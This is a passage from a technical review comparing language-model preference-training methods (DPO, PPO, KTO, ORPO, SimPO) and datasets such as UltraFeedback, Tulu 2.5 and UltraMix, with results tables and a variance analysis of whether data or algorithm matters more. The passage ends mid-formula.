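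KTO's ability to learn from unpaired or unbalanced labels gives it no advantage on UltraFeedback, because every prompt has one good and one bad response and DPO can use them all. KTO should rank higher as pairs become scarce or labels become unbalanced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends KTO when 90% of labels are good and 10% are bad, but does not test this recommendation.

The KTO paper did vary the balance of good and bad examples, and reports that KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. In this experiment, as in the paper's test with one response per prompt, DPO had complete, balanced data. The two results therefore show that KTO tolerates imbalance, but not how large its advantage would be if both methods were trained on the same unbalanced labels.

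KTO can also differ from DPO on balanced pairs, when the two responses are close in quality. *SeaPO* (2025) trained models with both methods on pairs whose rejected response was picked at random from the three not chosen, as in UltraFeedback's usual form, so both responses could be correct. KTO improved the model modestly, while DPO's results were slightly unstable. Making the pairs clearer by adding deliberate errors to the rejected responses raised DPO's result by almost 4 points, but KTO still did better.

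On UltraFeedback itself, Cho and colleagues found that neither KTO nor DPO was consistently better. They used a reward model as judge, with no length correction. KTO beat DPO on 57.6% of AlpacaEval 2 prompts with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and on 48.6% and 52.8% with two Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen2.5 results are too close to 50% to separate the methods.

### The quality of the chosen response

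With DPO, a model can learn something from two poor responses, because the method only requires one to be better than the other. ORPO adds a supervised term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response, even if the model could already write a better one. ORPO should therefore do better relative to DPO on datasets whose chosen responses are better than the model's own.

In UltraFeedback, the chosen response is the best of four from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, so it will often be better than what a newly fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model can write. A strong chat model has less to gain from imitating that response, and even less from imitating the best of five it wrote itself. This would explain why ORPO fell further behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the Instruct setups. The difference between the training responses and the model's own would also explain it, and those results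 cannot separate the two explanations.

Relabelling is a slightly better test because a stronger judge picked the chosen responses from the same pool, and the model stayed the same. As predicted, ORPO gained slightly more than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but so did SimPO and IPO, which have no supervised term.

*Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) tested a loss that combines a preference term with a supervised term that imitates a separate "gold" response. With noise in 50% or 100% of the preference pairs, it held up better than DPO, and the paper attributes this to the supervised term. However, the gold responses were kept free of noise. ORPO lacks this protection because it imitates the response labelled as preferred, which is the worse one when the label is flipped.

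A direct test would be to replace both responses in each pair with better or worse ones while keeping the quality gap between them the same. If the argument is right, this should change ORPO's score more than DPO's.

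## Does the choice of dataset matter more than the choice of algorithm?

The choice of dataset matters more on average than the choice between DPO and PPO. In the main study of this question, switching datasets changed the overall score by about 2.8 points on average, while switching algorithms changed it by 0.7. In coding, however, the algorithm made more difference than the data. The study did not test IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO, so it is only indirect evidence about how DPO variants rank.

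In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started every run from Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 13B trained with supervised fine-tuning. They released the resulting models as Tulu 2.5, which is often used as a name for the study too. They evaluated the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six category scores, so TruthfulQA, the only truthfulness benchmark, counts as much as the three instruction-following benchmarks together.

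### DPO on 14 datasets

The first experiment kept DPO fixed and varied the preference data across 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback. One version uses GPT-4's overall score for each response, and the other uses the average of GPT-4's four aspect scores.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
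| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | AI | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
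| Orca Pairs | AI | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | AI | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
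| Starting model | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |

The averages range from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on 11 of the 14 datasets improved the starting model, but five of those gave gains of less than half a point. The largest gains were in truthfulness and instruction following, while factuality stayed within a point of the starting model's score whichever dataset was used for training.

The number of pairs does not explain the order of the datasets. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, did as well as HH-RLHF, which has 17 times as many. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to HelpSteer's labels, which score separate aspects of each response, as UltraFeedback's do. Comparing the two versions of UltraFeedback tests this more directly. The aspect scores added 0.7 points there, as much as PPO gained over DPO on average in the next experiment.

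### DPO and PPO on five datasets

For the second experiment, they picked five of the datasets and trained with both algorithms on the same pairs. For PPO, they trained the reward model on those pairs and reused the prompts. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, while Chatbot Arena kept its 20,465. Each cell gives DPO's score, then PPO's:

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
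|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 55.3 / 56.0 | 50.9 / 52.0 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 52.8 / 54.4 | 61.0 / 62.2 |
| Nectar | 55.6 / 55.2 | 45.8 / 51.2 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 48.4 / 47.4 | 58.4 / 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 55.2 / 54.9 | 47.6 / 48.6 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 46.6 / 47.0 | 57.8 / 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 55.3 / 55.1 | 47.8 / 47.8 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 46.7 / 47.4 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
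| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 55.4 / 55.2 | 50.2 / 49.2 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 50.8 / 49.7 | 54.7 / 55.9 |
| PPO's mean lead | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO has the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and by 1.2 on both UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena. The datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms (Kendall's tau = 1).

The category scores are less uniform. On truthfulness, PPO beats DPO only on UltraFeedback and trails it by 2.0 to 8.0 points on the other four datasets. PPO's mean lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO lowered the safety score much more than PPO did. On the other four datasets, PPO is slightly behind on average. Coding is the only category in which PPO leads on all five datasets. DPO lowered the model's coding score on three of them, while PPO never lowered it.

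Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's overall lead is statistically significant, with p below 0.05 in a paired t-test, but the result is borderline. The same test gives p = 0.04 on the five published averages and 0.05 on averages recomputed from the category scores to avoid one round of rounding.

Using more of the same data helped more than switching to PPO did. DPO averaged 57.8 when trained on the full version of StackExchange, 58.1 on HH-RLHF and 59.2 on Nectar, each higher than PPO's score on the reduced version. PPO might also have improved with the full data, but this was not tested.

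### The 8% and the 2.5%

The paper's abstract reports that good preference data improves instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, and that PPO beats DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics. These two numbers are not comparable, although other writers have since compared them as the effect of data and the effect of the algorithm.

The 8% and 2.5% figures come from different benchmarks and have different baselines. The 8% is the gain from DPO on the best dataset over a model with no preference training, so it includes whatever DPO would have gained from ordinary preference data. The 2.5% is the difference between two algorithms that both use preference data. On instruction following alone, DPO on UltraFeedback scored 8.6 points above the starting model, and switching to PPO added 1.6. Isolating the effect of the dataset requires comparing UltraFeedback with another dataset. With DPO, UltraFeedback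 beats Nectar by 4.4 points on instruction following and HH-RLHF by 6.2.

Both numbers are also maxima, and choosing different maxima could make data and algorithm look equally important. For example, the two algorithms differ by 8.0 points on truthfulness on Nectar, although DPO is ahead there.

The study also compared 14 datasets but only two algorithms, and the best and worst of 14 will usually be further apart than the best and worst of two. If scores varied equally with the dataset and the algorithm and followed a normal distribution, the expected range for 14 datasets would be about three times the expected gap between two algorithms. The 9.5-point range across datasets is therefore comparable to a gap of about 3 points between two algorithms, which is still well above PPO's actual lead.

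Averaging over all pairs of datasets avoids this problem. In the second experiment, pairs of the five datasets differ by 2.8 points on average, whichever algorithm is used, while DPO and PPO differ by 0.7 points on average. By this measure, the choice of dataset matters about four times as much as the choice of algorithm.

### Chatbot Arena without the safety score

A single category could be responsible for much of that difference. Training with DPO on the 2023 Chatbot Arena data cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, while every other dataset among the five left it almost unchanged. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. These are the averages of the other five categories:

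| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 54.8 | 56.3 | +1.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 51.3 | −0.9 |
| Nectar | 51.4 | 51.9 | +0.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 50.7 | 50.9 | +0.2 |
| StackExchange | 49.7 | 50.2 | +0.5 |

Chatbot Arena rises from last place to second with DPO and to third with PPO. The datasets therefore no longer rank in the same order under both algorithms, and Kendall's tau falls to 0.8. PPO also loses its lead over DPO on Chatbot Arena, and its mean lead across the five datasets halves to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

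Training on Chatbot Arena does reduce safety, which gives a developer good reason to avoid it. But the dataset is second only to UltraFeedback for instruction following, so calling it the worst of the five is misleading.

Data still matters more than the algorithm when safety is excluded. Two datasets differ by 2.5 points on average, and the algorithms differ by 0.7 if we ignore which one is ahead. Much of the remaining gap between datasets is due to UltraFeedback. If we leave it out too, the figures fall to 1.1 for datasets and 0.5 for algorithms. For a developer choosing among the other four datasets, the data would still matter more, but neither choice would make much difference outside safety.

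### Splitting the variance

Average gaps leave out one possibility, which is that the better algorithm depends on the data. A two-way analysis of variance separates that from the general effects of data and algorithm. *TabReliBench* (2026), an evaluation of models for tabular data, applies the same method to datasets and models. It treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = grand mean + data effect + algorithm effect + interaction

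The grand mean is the average of all ten scores, here 58.06. The effect of a dataset or an algorithm is its mean minus the grand mean. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the grand mean and both effects. For example, UltraFeedback has a mean of 61.60, so its effect is +3.54, and PPO's effect is +0.34. Adding both effects to the grand mean gives 61.94. PPO on UltraFeedback scored 62.2, so the interaction is +0.26.

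Squaring each part and adding up the squares over all ten scores gives the total variation and its three components:

total (44.8) = data (43.1) + algorithm (1.2) + interaction (0.5)

The data therefore accounts for 96% of the variation in the averages, the algorithm for 3% and the interaction for 1%. These shares still favor the data, because five datasets allow four independent differences and two algorithms allow only one. Dividing each factor's sum of squares by its number of independent differences gives 10.8 for the data and 1.2 for the algorithm, so the data has about nine times the effect in squared units.

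Repeating the calculation for each category gives more varied results. The last two columns give the average gap in points between two datasets and between DPO and PPO, regardless of which is ahead.

| Score | Data (%) | Algorithm (%) | Interaction (%) | Gap between datasets | Gap between algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six categories | 96 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Average without safety | 95 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
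| Instruction following | 96 | 0 | 4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Safety | 89 | 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Truthfulness | 88 | 5 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Reasoning | 52 | 12 | 35 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Coding | 43 | 37 | 20 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Factuality | 50 | 2 | 48 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The dataset matters more than the algorithm in instruction following, safety and truthfulness. In coding, switching from DPO to PPO changes the score more than switching datasets does, seemingly because PPO makes coding less sensitive to the data. PPO's coding scores are all between 45.6 and 47.7, while DPO's range from 39.0 to 45.9. In reasoning, a third of the variation comes from the interaction between dataset and algorithm, mostly because PPO gained 5.4 points on Nectar and almost nothing on average on the other datasets. The shares of variation in factuality mean very little, since all ten scores are within 1.1 points of one another.

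Some of these differences cancel out in the overall average. On Nectar, PPO's 8-point deficit in truthfulness almost entirely offsets its large leads in reasoning and coding.

*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of bilingual pretraining that uses the same kind of analysis, notes two limits that also apply here. With only one run per combination, the analysis can't separate interaction from random noise. The shares also depend on which options the experiment includes. Replacing Chatbot Arena with a more ordinary dataset would reduce the data's share, and adding a badly tuned algorithm would increase the algorithm's share.

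Noise between runs makes algorithms harder to compare than datasets. Ivison and colleagues repeated a PPO run on UltraFeedback with the same setup and got an average of 61.7 instead of 62.2. That half-point difference is small compared with the gaps between most of the datasets, but it equals most of PPO's mean lead over DPO.

Interaction also makes it harder to credit a gain to one cause. Moving from DPO on the reduced HH-RLHF data to PPO on UltraFeedback raises the average from 57.8 to 62.2, or 4.4 points. Changing the data first adds 3.2 points and then changing the algorithm adds 1.2, whereas changing the algorithm first adds 0.1 and then changing the data adds 4.3. Lambert, one of the study's co-authors, puts the data change first in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. Starting from the model without preference training, Lambert attributes 1.3 points to DPO on the full HH-RLHF data, 2.9 to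 the switch to UltraFeedback and 1.2 to the switch to PPO. These numbers are correct, but the gain from PPO would have been much smaller if that switch had come before the switch to UltraFeedback.

### Reward models and Llama 3

PPO also depends on a reward model, which a developer can improve without changing the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues tried two sizes, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained each either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of datasets. They then ran PPO with UltraFeedback's prompts:

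| Reward model | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the score on GSM8K's mathematics problems by 5 points but the average by only 0.6. Reward models of both sizes lowered the average when trained on the mixture, even though it included human-labelled mathematics data. The 13B model trained on the mixture led to the lowest average after PPO, although it had by far the best score on RewardBench, which measures how well reward models pick the better response.

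With the best reward model, PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback grew from 1.2 points to 1.8. That is still less than the 2.6 points DPO gained when UltraFeedback replaced the reduced version of Nectar. Choosing prompts closer to the test problems helped PPO on mathematics but had little or no effect on overall performance.

Ivison and colleagues also compared the algorithms on a Llama 3 model. PPO again scores higher than DPO in their table, but they report the opposite in the text. Lambert writes in the *RLHF roundup* that early attempts to use PPO on other base models had been less successful than on Llama 2. It is therefore unclear how far PPO's small lead extends beyond the model in the main experiments.

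### From PPO to the DPO variants

In the same post, Lambert concludes more broadly from the study that the differences between variants of an algorithm are normally smaller than those between popular datasets. He makes this point while counting the seven loss functions then available for DPO in TRL, a widely used training library. The study compared none of those losses with one another, though his conclusion may well be true.

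The gaps between DPO variants on UltraFeedback can be larger than the gap between DPO and PPO, even though the variants are all offline methods with similar losses. In the *Tulu 3* runs on UltraFeedback, which also used a broad suite, SimPO scored at least 2.3 points below DPO. That is almost twice the largest gap between DPO and PPO in the Tulu 2.5 averages.

A broad average can also hide the differences that rankings of variants usually measure. Instruction following is one of six categories, and AlpacaEval 2 is one of its three benchmarks, so AlpacaEval 2 makes up 1/18 of the overall score. PPO led DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 3.4 points, which added only about 0.2 points to its overall lead. A variant that led by 4 points on AlpacaEval 2 alone would also gain about 0.2 points overall.

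A proper test for the variants has to change both the loss and the data. Li estimated that the loss is worth about 1 point, but with the training data held fixed, while *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared datasets with DPO held fixed. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, did vary both. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of preference pairs, all built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

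- UltraFeedback's existing responses and labels
- pairs of the model's own responses, labelled by GPT-4 Turbo
- the model's own response as the rejected one and GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of it as the chosen one
- the model's own response as the rejected one and a new answer by GPT-4 Turbo as the chosen one

The losses included DPO, a version of KTO for pairs, and two forms of Anchored Preference Optimization. APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but the rejected one more. The test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints from one training run:

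| Preference pairs | DPO | Paired KTO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's own | −0.7 | −2.9 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Model's own responses | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions | −1.7 | +0.8 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new answers | −6.9 | −5.2 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

The choice of dataset explains 56% of the variance in this table, the choice of loss 11%, and the interaction between them 33%. Most of the dataset's share comes from the last row, where every loss made the model worse. Without that row, the dataset explains only 11%, the loss 6%, and the interaction 83%. The effect of each choice then depends on the other, so there is no useful general answer to which matters more.

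The ranking of DPO and KTO depends on the dataset. Their averages over the four datasets are 0.2 points apart, but DPO leads by 1.1 to 2.2 points on the first two datasets and KTO by 1.7 to 2.5 on the other two. The same reversal appears on a second version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, although KTO's lead on the revised responses shrinks to 0.2 points.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues expected the best algorithm to depend on the dataset. About 80% of the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback pairs came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so making those responses more likely could harm the model. APO-down avoids doing so, and it did best on these pairs. On pairs whose chosen responses GPT-4 Turbo had improved, APO-zero did best and APO-down did badly.

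The size of the interaction is uncertain. Each combination had a single training run, so some of the interaction is noise. All the losses also used the same learning rate and a β of 0.1, which may have suited some combinations better than others. Tuning each combination separately might shrink the gaps, as separate tuning did for pairwise losses on UltraFeedback.

### How a later survey used the numbers

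In their survey of preference-training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) cite the Tulu 2.5 study as evidence that data quality matters more than the algorithm. They compare an 8% improvement from better data with a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO, but don't mention that the two figures come from different benchmarks and baselines. They conclude that the field may be working on the wrong variable.

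The survey then recommends SimPO as the default for most developers with moderate computing power and reasonable data. The two positions are compatible, since a developer with good data still has to choose a loss. But the Tulu 2.5 study did not test SimPO, so it cannot support this choice. The survey instead relies on the claim that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO, citing the paper that introduced SimPO. SimPO does outperform DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback in Meng and colleagues' setups, but this advantage often disappears or reverses with other data or benchmarks.

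Raheja and Pochhi also cite the study as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good. The five-dataset table gives little support for this. DPO comes closest to PPO on HH-RLHF, which improved the starting model by only about a point. On UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO's lead is 1.2 points, as large as on any of the others.

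## Is the ranking of datasets itself stable?

The ranking of datasets is only partly stable. In the broadest comparison, one large mix of preference data came first with all eight models, but the order of the other datasets varied by model. A specialised dataset always beat the mix on coding. Even when the prompts stay the same, the best set of responses can depend on the model and the benchmark.

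### Five datasets and two models

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the same example answers, then trained each with DPO on one preference dataset at a time. They kept the training settings fixed and compared five datasets:

- TuluDPO, a general-purpose mix that the Tulu 3 developers assembled from many sources, including UltraFeedback
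- the ORPO mix, a collection of high-scoring public pairs (the paper calls it "ORPO" because its creator intended it for training with that loss, but here it is data for DPO)
- UltraFeedback
- HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings that is newer than the HelpSteer data in the Tulu 2.5 study
- Code-Preference-Pairs, which pairs working programs with versions that contain deliberate bugs

The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks: the 12 in the two Open LLM Leaderboards, plus HumanEval and HumanEval+, which test whether a model's code works.

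| Dataset | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | about 61,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 55,000 | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| SFT model | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |

TuluDPO ranks first and UltraFeedback third with both models. HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs swap places, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.8. On Qwen, the ORPO mix and UltraFeedback are 0.13 points apart, well within the half-point difference between repeated runs in the Tulu 2.5 study.

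Code-Preference-Pairs ranks higher with Qwen than with Llama because it lowers Qwen's other scores less. It raised the HumanEval score by 12 to 13 points with both models. With Llama, the average of the 12 other tests fell from 50.0 to 48.4, and the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell by 9.9 points. With Qwen, the average stayed at 55.3.

### Reversals between tasks

The order changes much more on single tests. Each cell gives the score with Llama, then with Qwen:

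| Dataset | IFEval (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 80.4 / 78.0 | 79.5 / 76.8 | 57.9 / 60.3 | 67.2 / 80.5 |
| ORPO mix | 71.7 / 73.0 | 82.0 / 77.3 | 56.9 / 60.1 | 64.6 / 78.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.6 / 75.7 | 78.5 / 74.9 | 56.9 / 60.3 | 61.6 / 76.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.9 / 70.2 | 76.9 / 71.9 | 54.5 / 59.6 | 59.2 / 76.3 |
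| Code-Preference-Pairs | 69.9 / 71.1 | 76.4 / 72.2 | 45.1 / 59.6 | 70.7 / 84.5 |
| SFT model | 72.5 / 68.1 | 76.2 / 71.3 | 55.0 / 59.2 | 57.9 / 72.7 |

TuluDPO comes first outright on only 7 of the 14 tests with Llama and 6 with Qwen. Code-Preference-Pairs comes first on both coding tests with both models. One of those tests, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so a lead of 3 or 4 points over TuluDPO with one model could be chance. But Code-Preference-Pairs also beat the other four datasets on both coding tests with all six of the other models Djuhera and colleagues trained.

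The ranking of the five datasets on IFEval depends on the model. HelpSteer2 ranks second with Llama and last with Qwen. UltraFeedback ranks second with Qwen, but Llama trained on it follows instructions slightly worse than the SFT model.

The ORPO mix ranks first on GSM8K with both models. Mathematics makes up 29% of the ORPO mix, compared with 17% of TuluDPO and 4% of UltraFeedback. But TuluDPO has over three times as many mathematics pairs as the ORPO mix, and it leads on the harder MATH test.

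### Size and shared origins

TuluDPO ranks first partly because of its size. Training made one pass over each dataset in batches of 128 pairs, or about 2,130 updates for TuluDPO, 345 for the ORPO mix and 83 for HelpSteer2. The comparison therefore measures how much each whole dataset helps, without separating the quality of its pairs from their number.

More pairs are not always better, though. The ORPO mix scores higher than UltraFeedback with fewer pairs. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) selected 10% of UltraFeedback, favoring pairs with a clear quality gap according to several reward signals. Models trained on that subset scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on the full set. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that, in a safety experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, DPO did better with 5,406 filtered pairs than with the larger original set.

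The comparison may also have favored TuluDPO. The Tulu 3 developers created both TuluDPO and the data that Djuhera and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues also copied the learning rate and β from Tulu 3, so the settings may suit TuluDPO better than the other datasets.

Any advantage TuluDPO gained from the SFT data used for Llama and Qwen is unlikely to explain the whole result. TuluDPO also ranked first of the five datasets on the six other models, which had been through SFT on different data. Its lead over the next dataset on those six was 0.2 to 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 on Llama and 1.0 on Qwen.

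### When a reward model disagrees with the labels

Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels by scoring both responses in each pair with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The chosen response got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs in TuluDPO, the ORPO mix, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The scores matched the labels more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful answer.

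This does not mean that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong. Suppose that the labels are right for a share q of pairs, that the reward model is right for a share a, and that their mistakes are independent. The share of pairs on which they agree is then

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If a reward model agrees with a dataset's labels on 75% of pairs and is itself right on 75%, every label could be correct. If it is right on 80%, about 92% of the labels are correct, and at 90%, about 81% are, assuming its errors are independent of the label errors. Many pairs also have no clear winner. Djuhera and colleagues note that people agreed with UltraFeedback's labels only 59 to 68% of the time and that GPT-4 often gave both responses the same score.

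FsfairX's mistakes are probably not independent of UltraFeedback's, because its training data included UltraFeedback. If the reward model learned some of the dataset's mistakes, the two will agree on pairs where both are wrong.

Reward signals are also inconsistent with one another. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the quality gaps measured by an outside reward model and those implied by a small DPO-trained model. Even among pairs selected for their large gap under one strong reward model, some were ambiguous under another with a similar benchmark score.

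A more practical test is to remove the disputed pairs and train again. Djuhera and colleagues did this for all five datasets and both main models. The average score rose in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the order of the datasets stayed the same. The disputed pairs were therefore less useful for training, but the test doesn't show whether they were mislabelled or just close calls.

### UltraMix

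Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the other five. An AI model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and identified the type of task. They kept pairs whose prompts were good and not very easy, and whose chosen response FsfairX preferred. From each dataset's remaining pairs, they removed the quarter with the lowest-scoring chosen responses, except that they kept only the top fifth of Code-Preference-Pairs so that code would not dominate. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 pairs.

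This first version was weak on some coding, mathematics and instruction-following tests, so they added about 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 on reasoning and information-seeking. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, which supplied 81% of them.

The published composition doesn't quite fit this account, in which the later steps only add data. UltraFeedback's share falls from 15% of the first version to 4% of the last, a loss of about 17,000 pairs. Removing duplicates might explain some of the loss. The discrepancy makes it hard to credit the improvement to the final 3,000 pairs, as the paper does.

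The table below shows the average scores for the six other models. The scores of the ORPO mix and UltraFeedback are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed tables, so both are in one column, with the higher score first.

| Model | SFT model | TuluDPO | ORPO mix and UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Code-Preference-Pairs | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 44.90 | 47.66 | 46.66, 46.45 | 45.38 | 45.06 | 49.60 |
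| OLMo-2-7B | 45.04 | 48.27 | 47.26, 47.08 | 45.78 | 46.51 | 50.02 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | 46.61 | 50.87 | 49.55, 45.69 | 46.51 | 45.92 | 52.04 |
| Instella-3B | 43.53 | 45.59 | 44.88, 43.69 | 43.94 | 43.72 | 46.88 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | 34.04 | 35.31 | 35.13, 34.05 | 33.66 | 32.63 | 36.57 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.29 | 37.63 | 36.56, 35.68 | 34.99 | 35.30 | 38.74 |

UltraMix beats TuluDPO with all six models by 1.1 to 1.9 points, and with Llama and Qwen by 2.1 and 2.5. However, Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the mix after seeing how the first version did on these benchmarks, so the lead might be smaller on new ones. On HumanEval, Code-Preference-Pairs beats UltraMix with seven of the eight models and ties it with the eighth.

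The order of the lower-ranked datasets remains unsettled. With SmolLM-3-3B, either the ORPO mix or UltraFeedback ranks last of the original five, 3.9 points below the other, but the tables conflict on which. HelpSteer2 beats Code-Preference-Pairs with five of the eight models and loses with three.

### The same datasets under another loss

All these results come from length-normalized DPO. The appendices contain no runs with IPO, KTO, SimPO or the ORPO loss, so the study can't show whether the datasets would rank in the same order under those losses.

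The Tulu 2.5 datasets kept their overall order when PPO replaced DPO. But in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' single runs, the pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's revisions ranked third of four datasets under DPO and first under paired KTO. Kendall's tau between the two orders is only 0.33.

### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

If a ranking of whole datasets is unreliable, a developer might instead look for a property that makes pairs useful. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the most important one is the quality of the chosen response. They collected five responses to each prompt from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, and ranked them with a reward model from best to worst. They then trained the Tulu 3 SFT model with DPO on different combinations. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs:

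| Chosen response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| SFT model | – | 12.7 | 12.7 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best quality raises the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moves it by at most 2.9. The pattern is weaker on the other benchmarks, such as GSM8K, where the scores don't rise steadily.

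Improving the chosen response also widens its quality gap over the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons that held the gap nearly constant. Wider gaps raised it by only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the chosen responses were held constant. Per unit of reward model score, the win rate rose 2.3 to 4.0 points for better chosen responses and 0.3 to 0.9 points for wider gaps.

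They also trained the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback responses, without using any rejected responses. This supervised training scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, close to DPO's 36.5. It scored lower than DPO on IFEval (74.1 against 77.4) and TruthfulQA (57.1 against 62.2), so the rejected responses helped on those tests.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing. Let π_w(y|x) and π_l(y|x) be the probabilities that a response y appears as the chosen or the rejected response to a prompt. If the dataset draws the two responses independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

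π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

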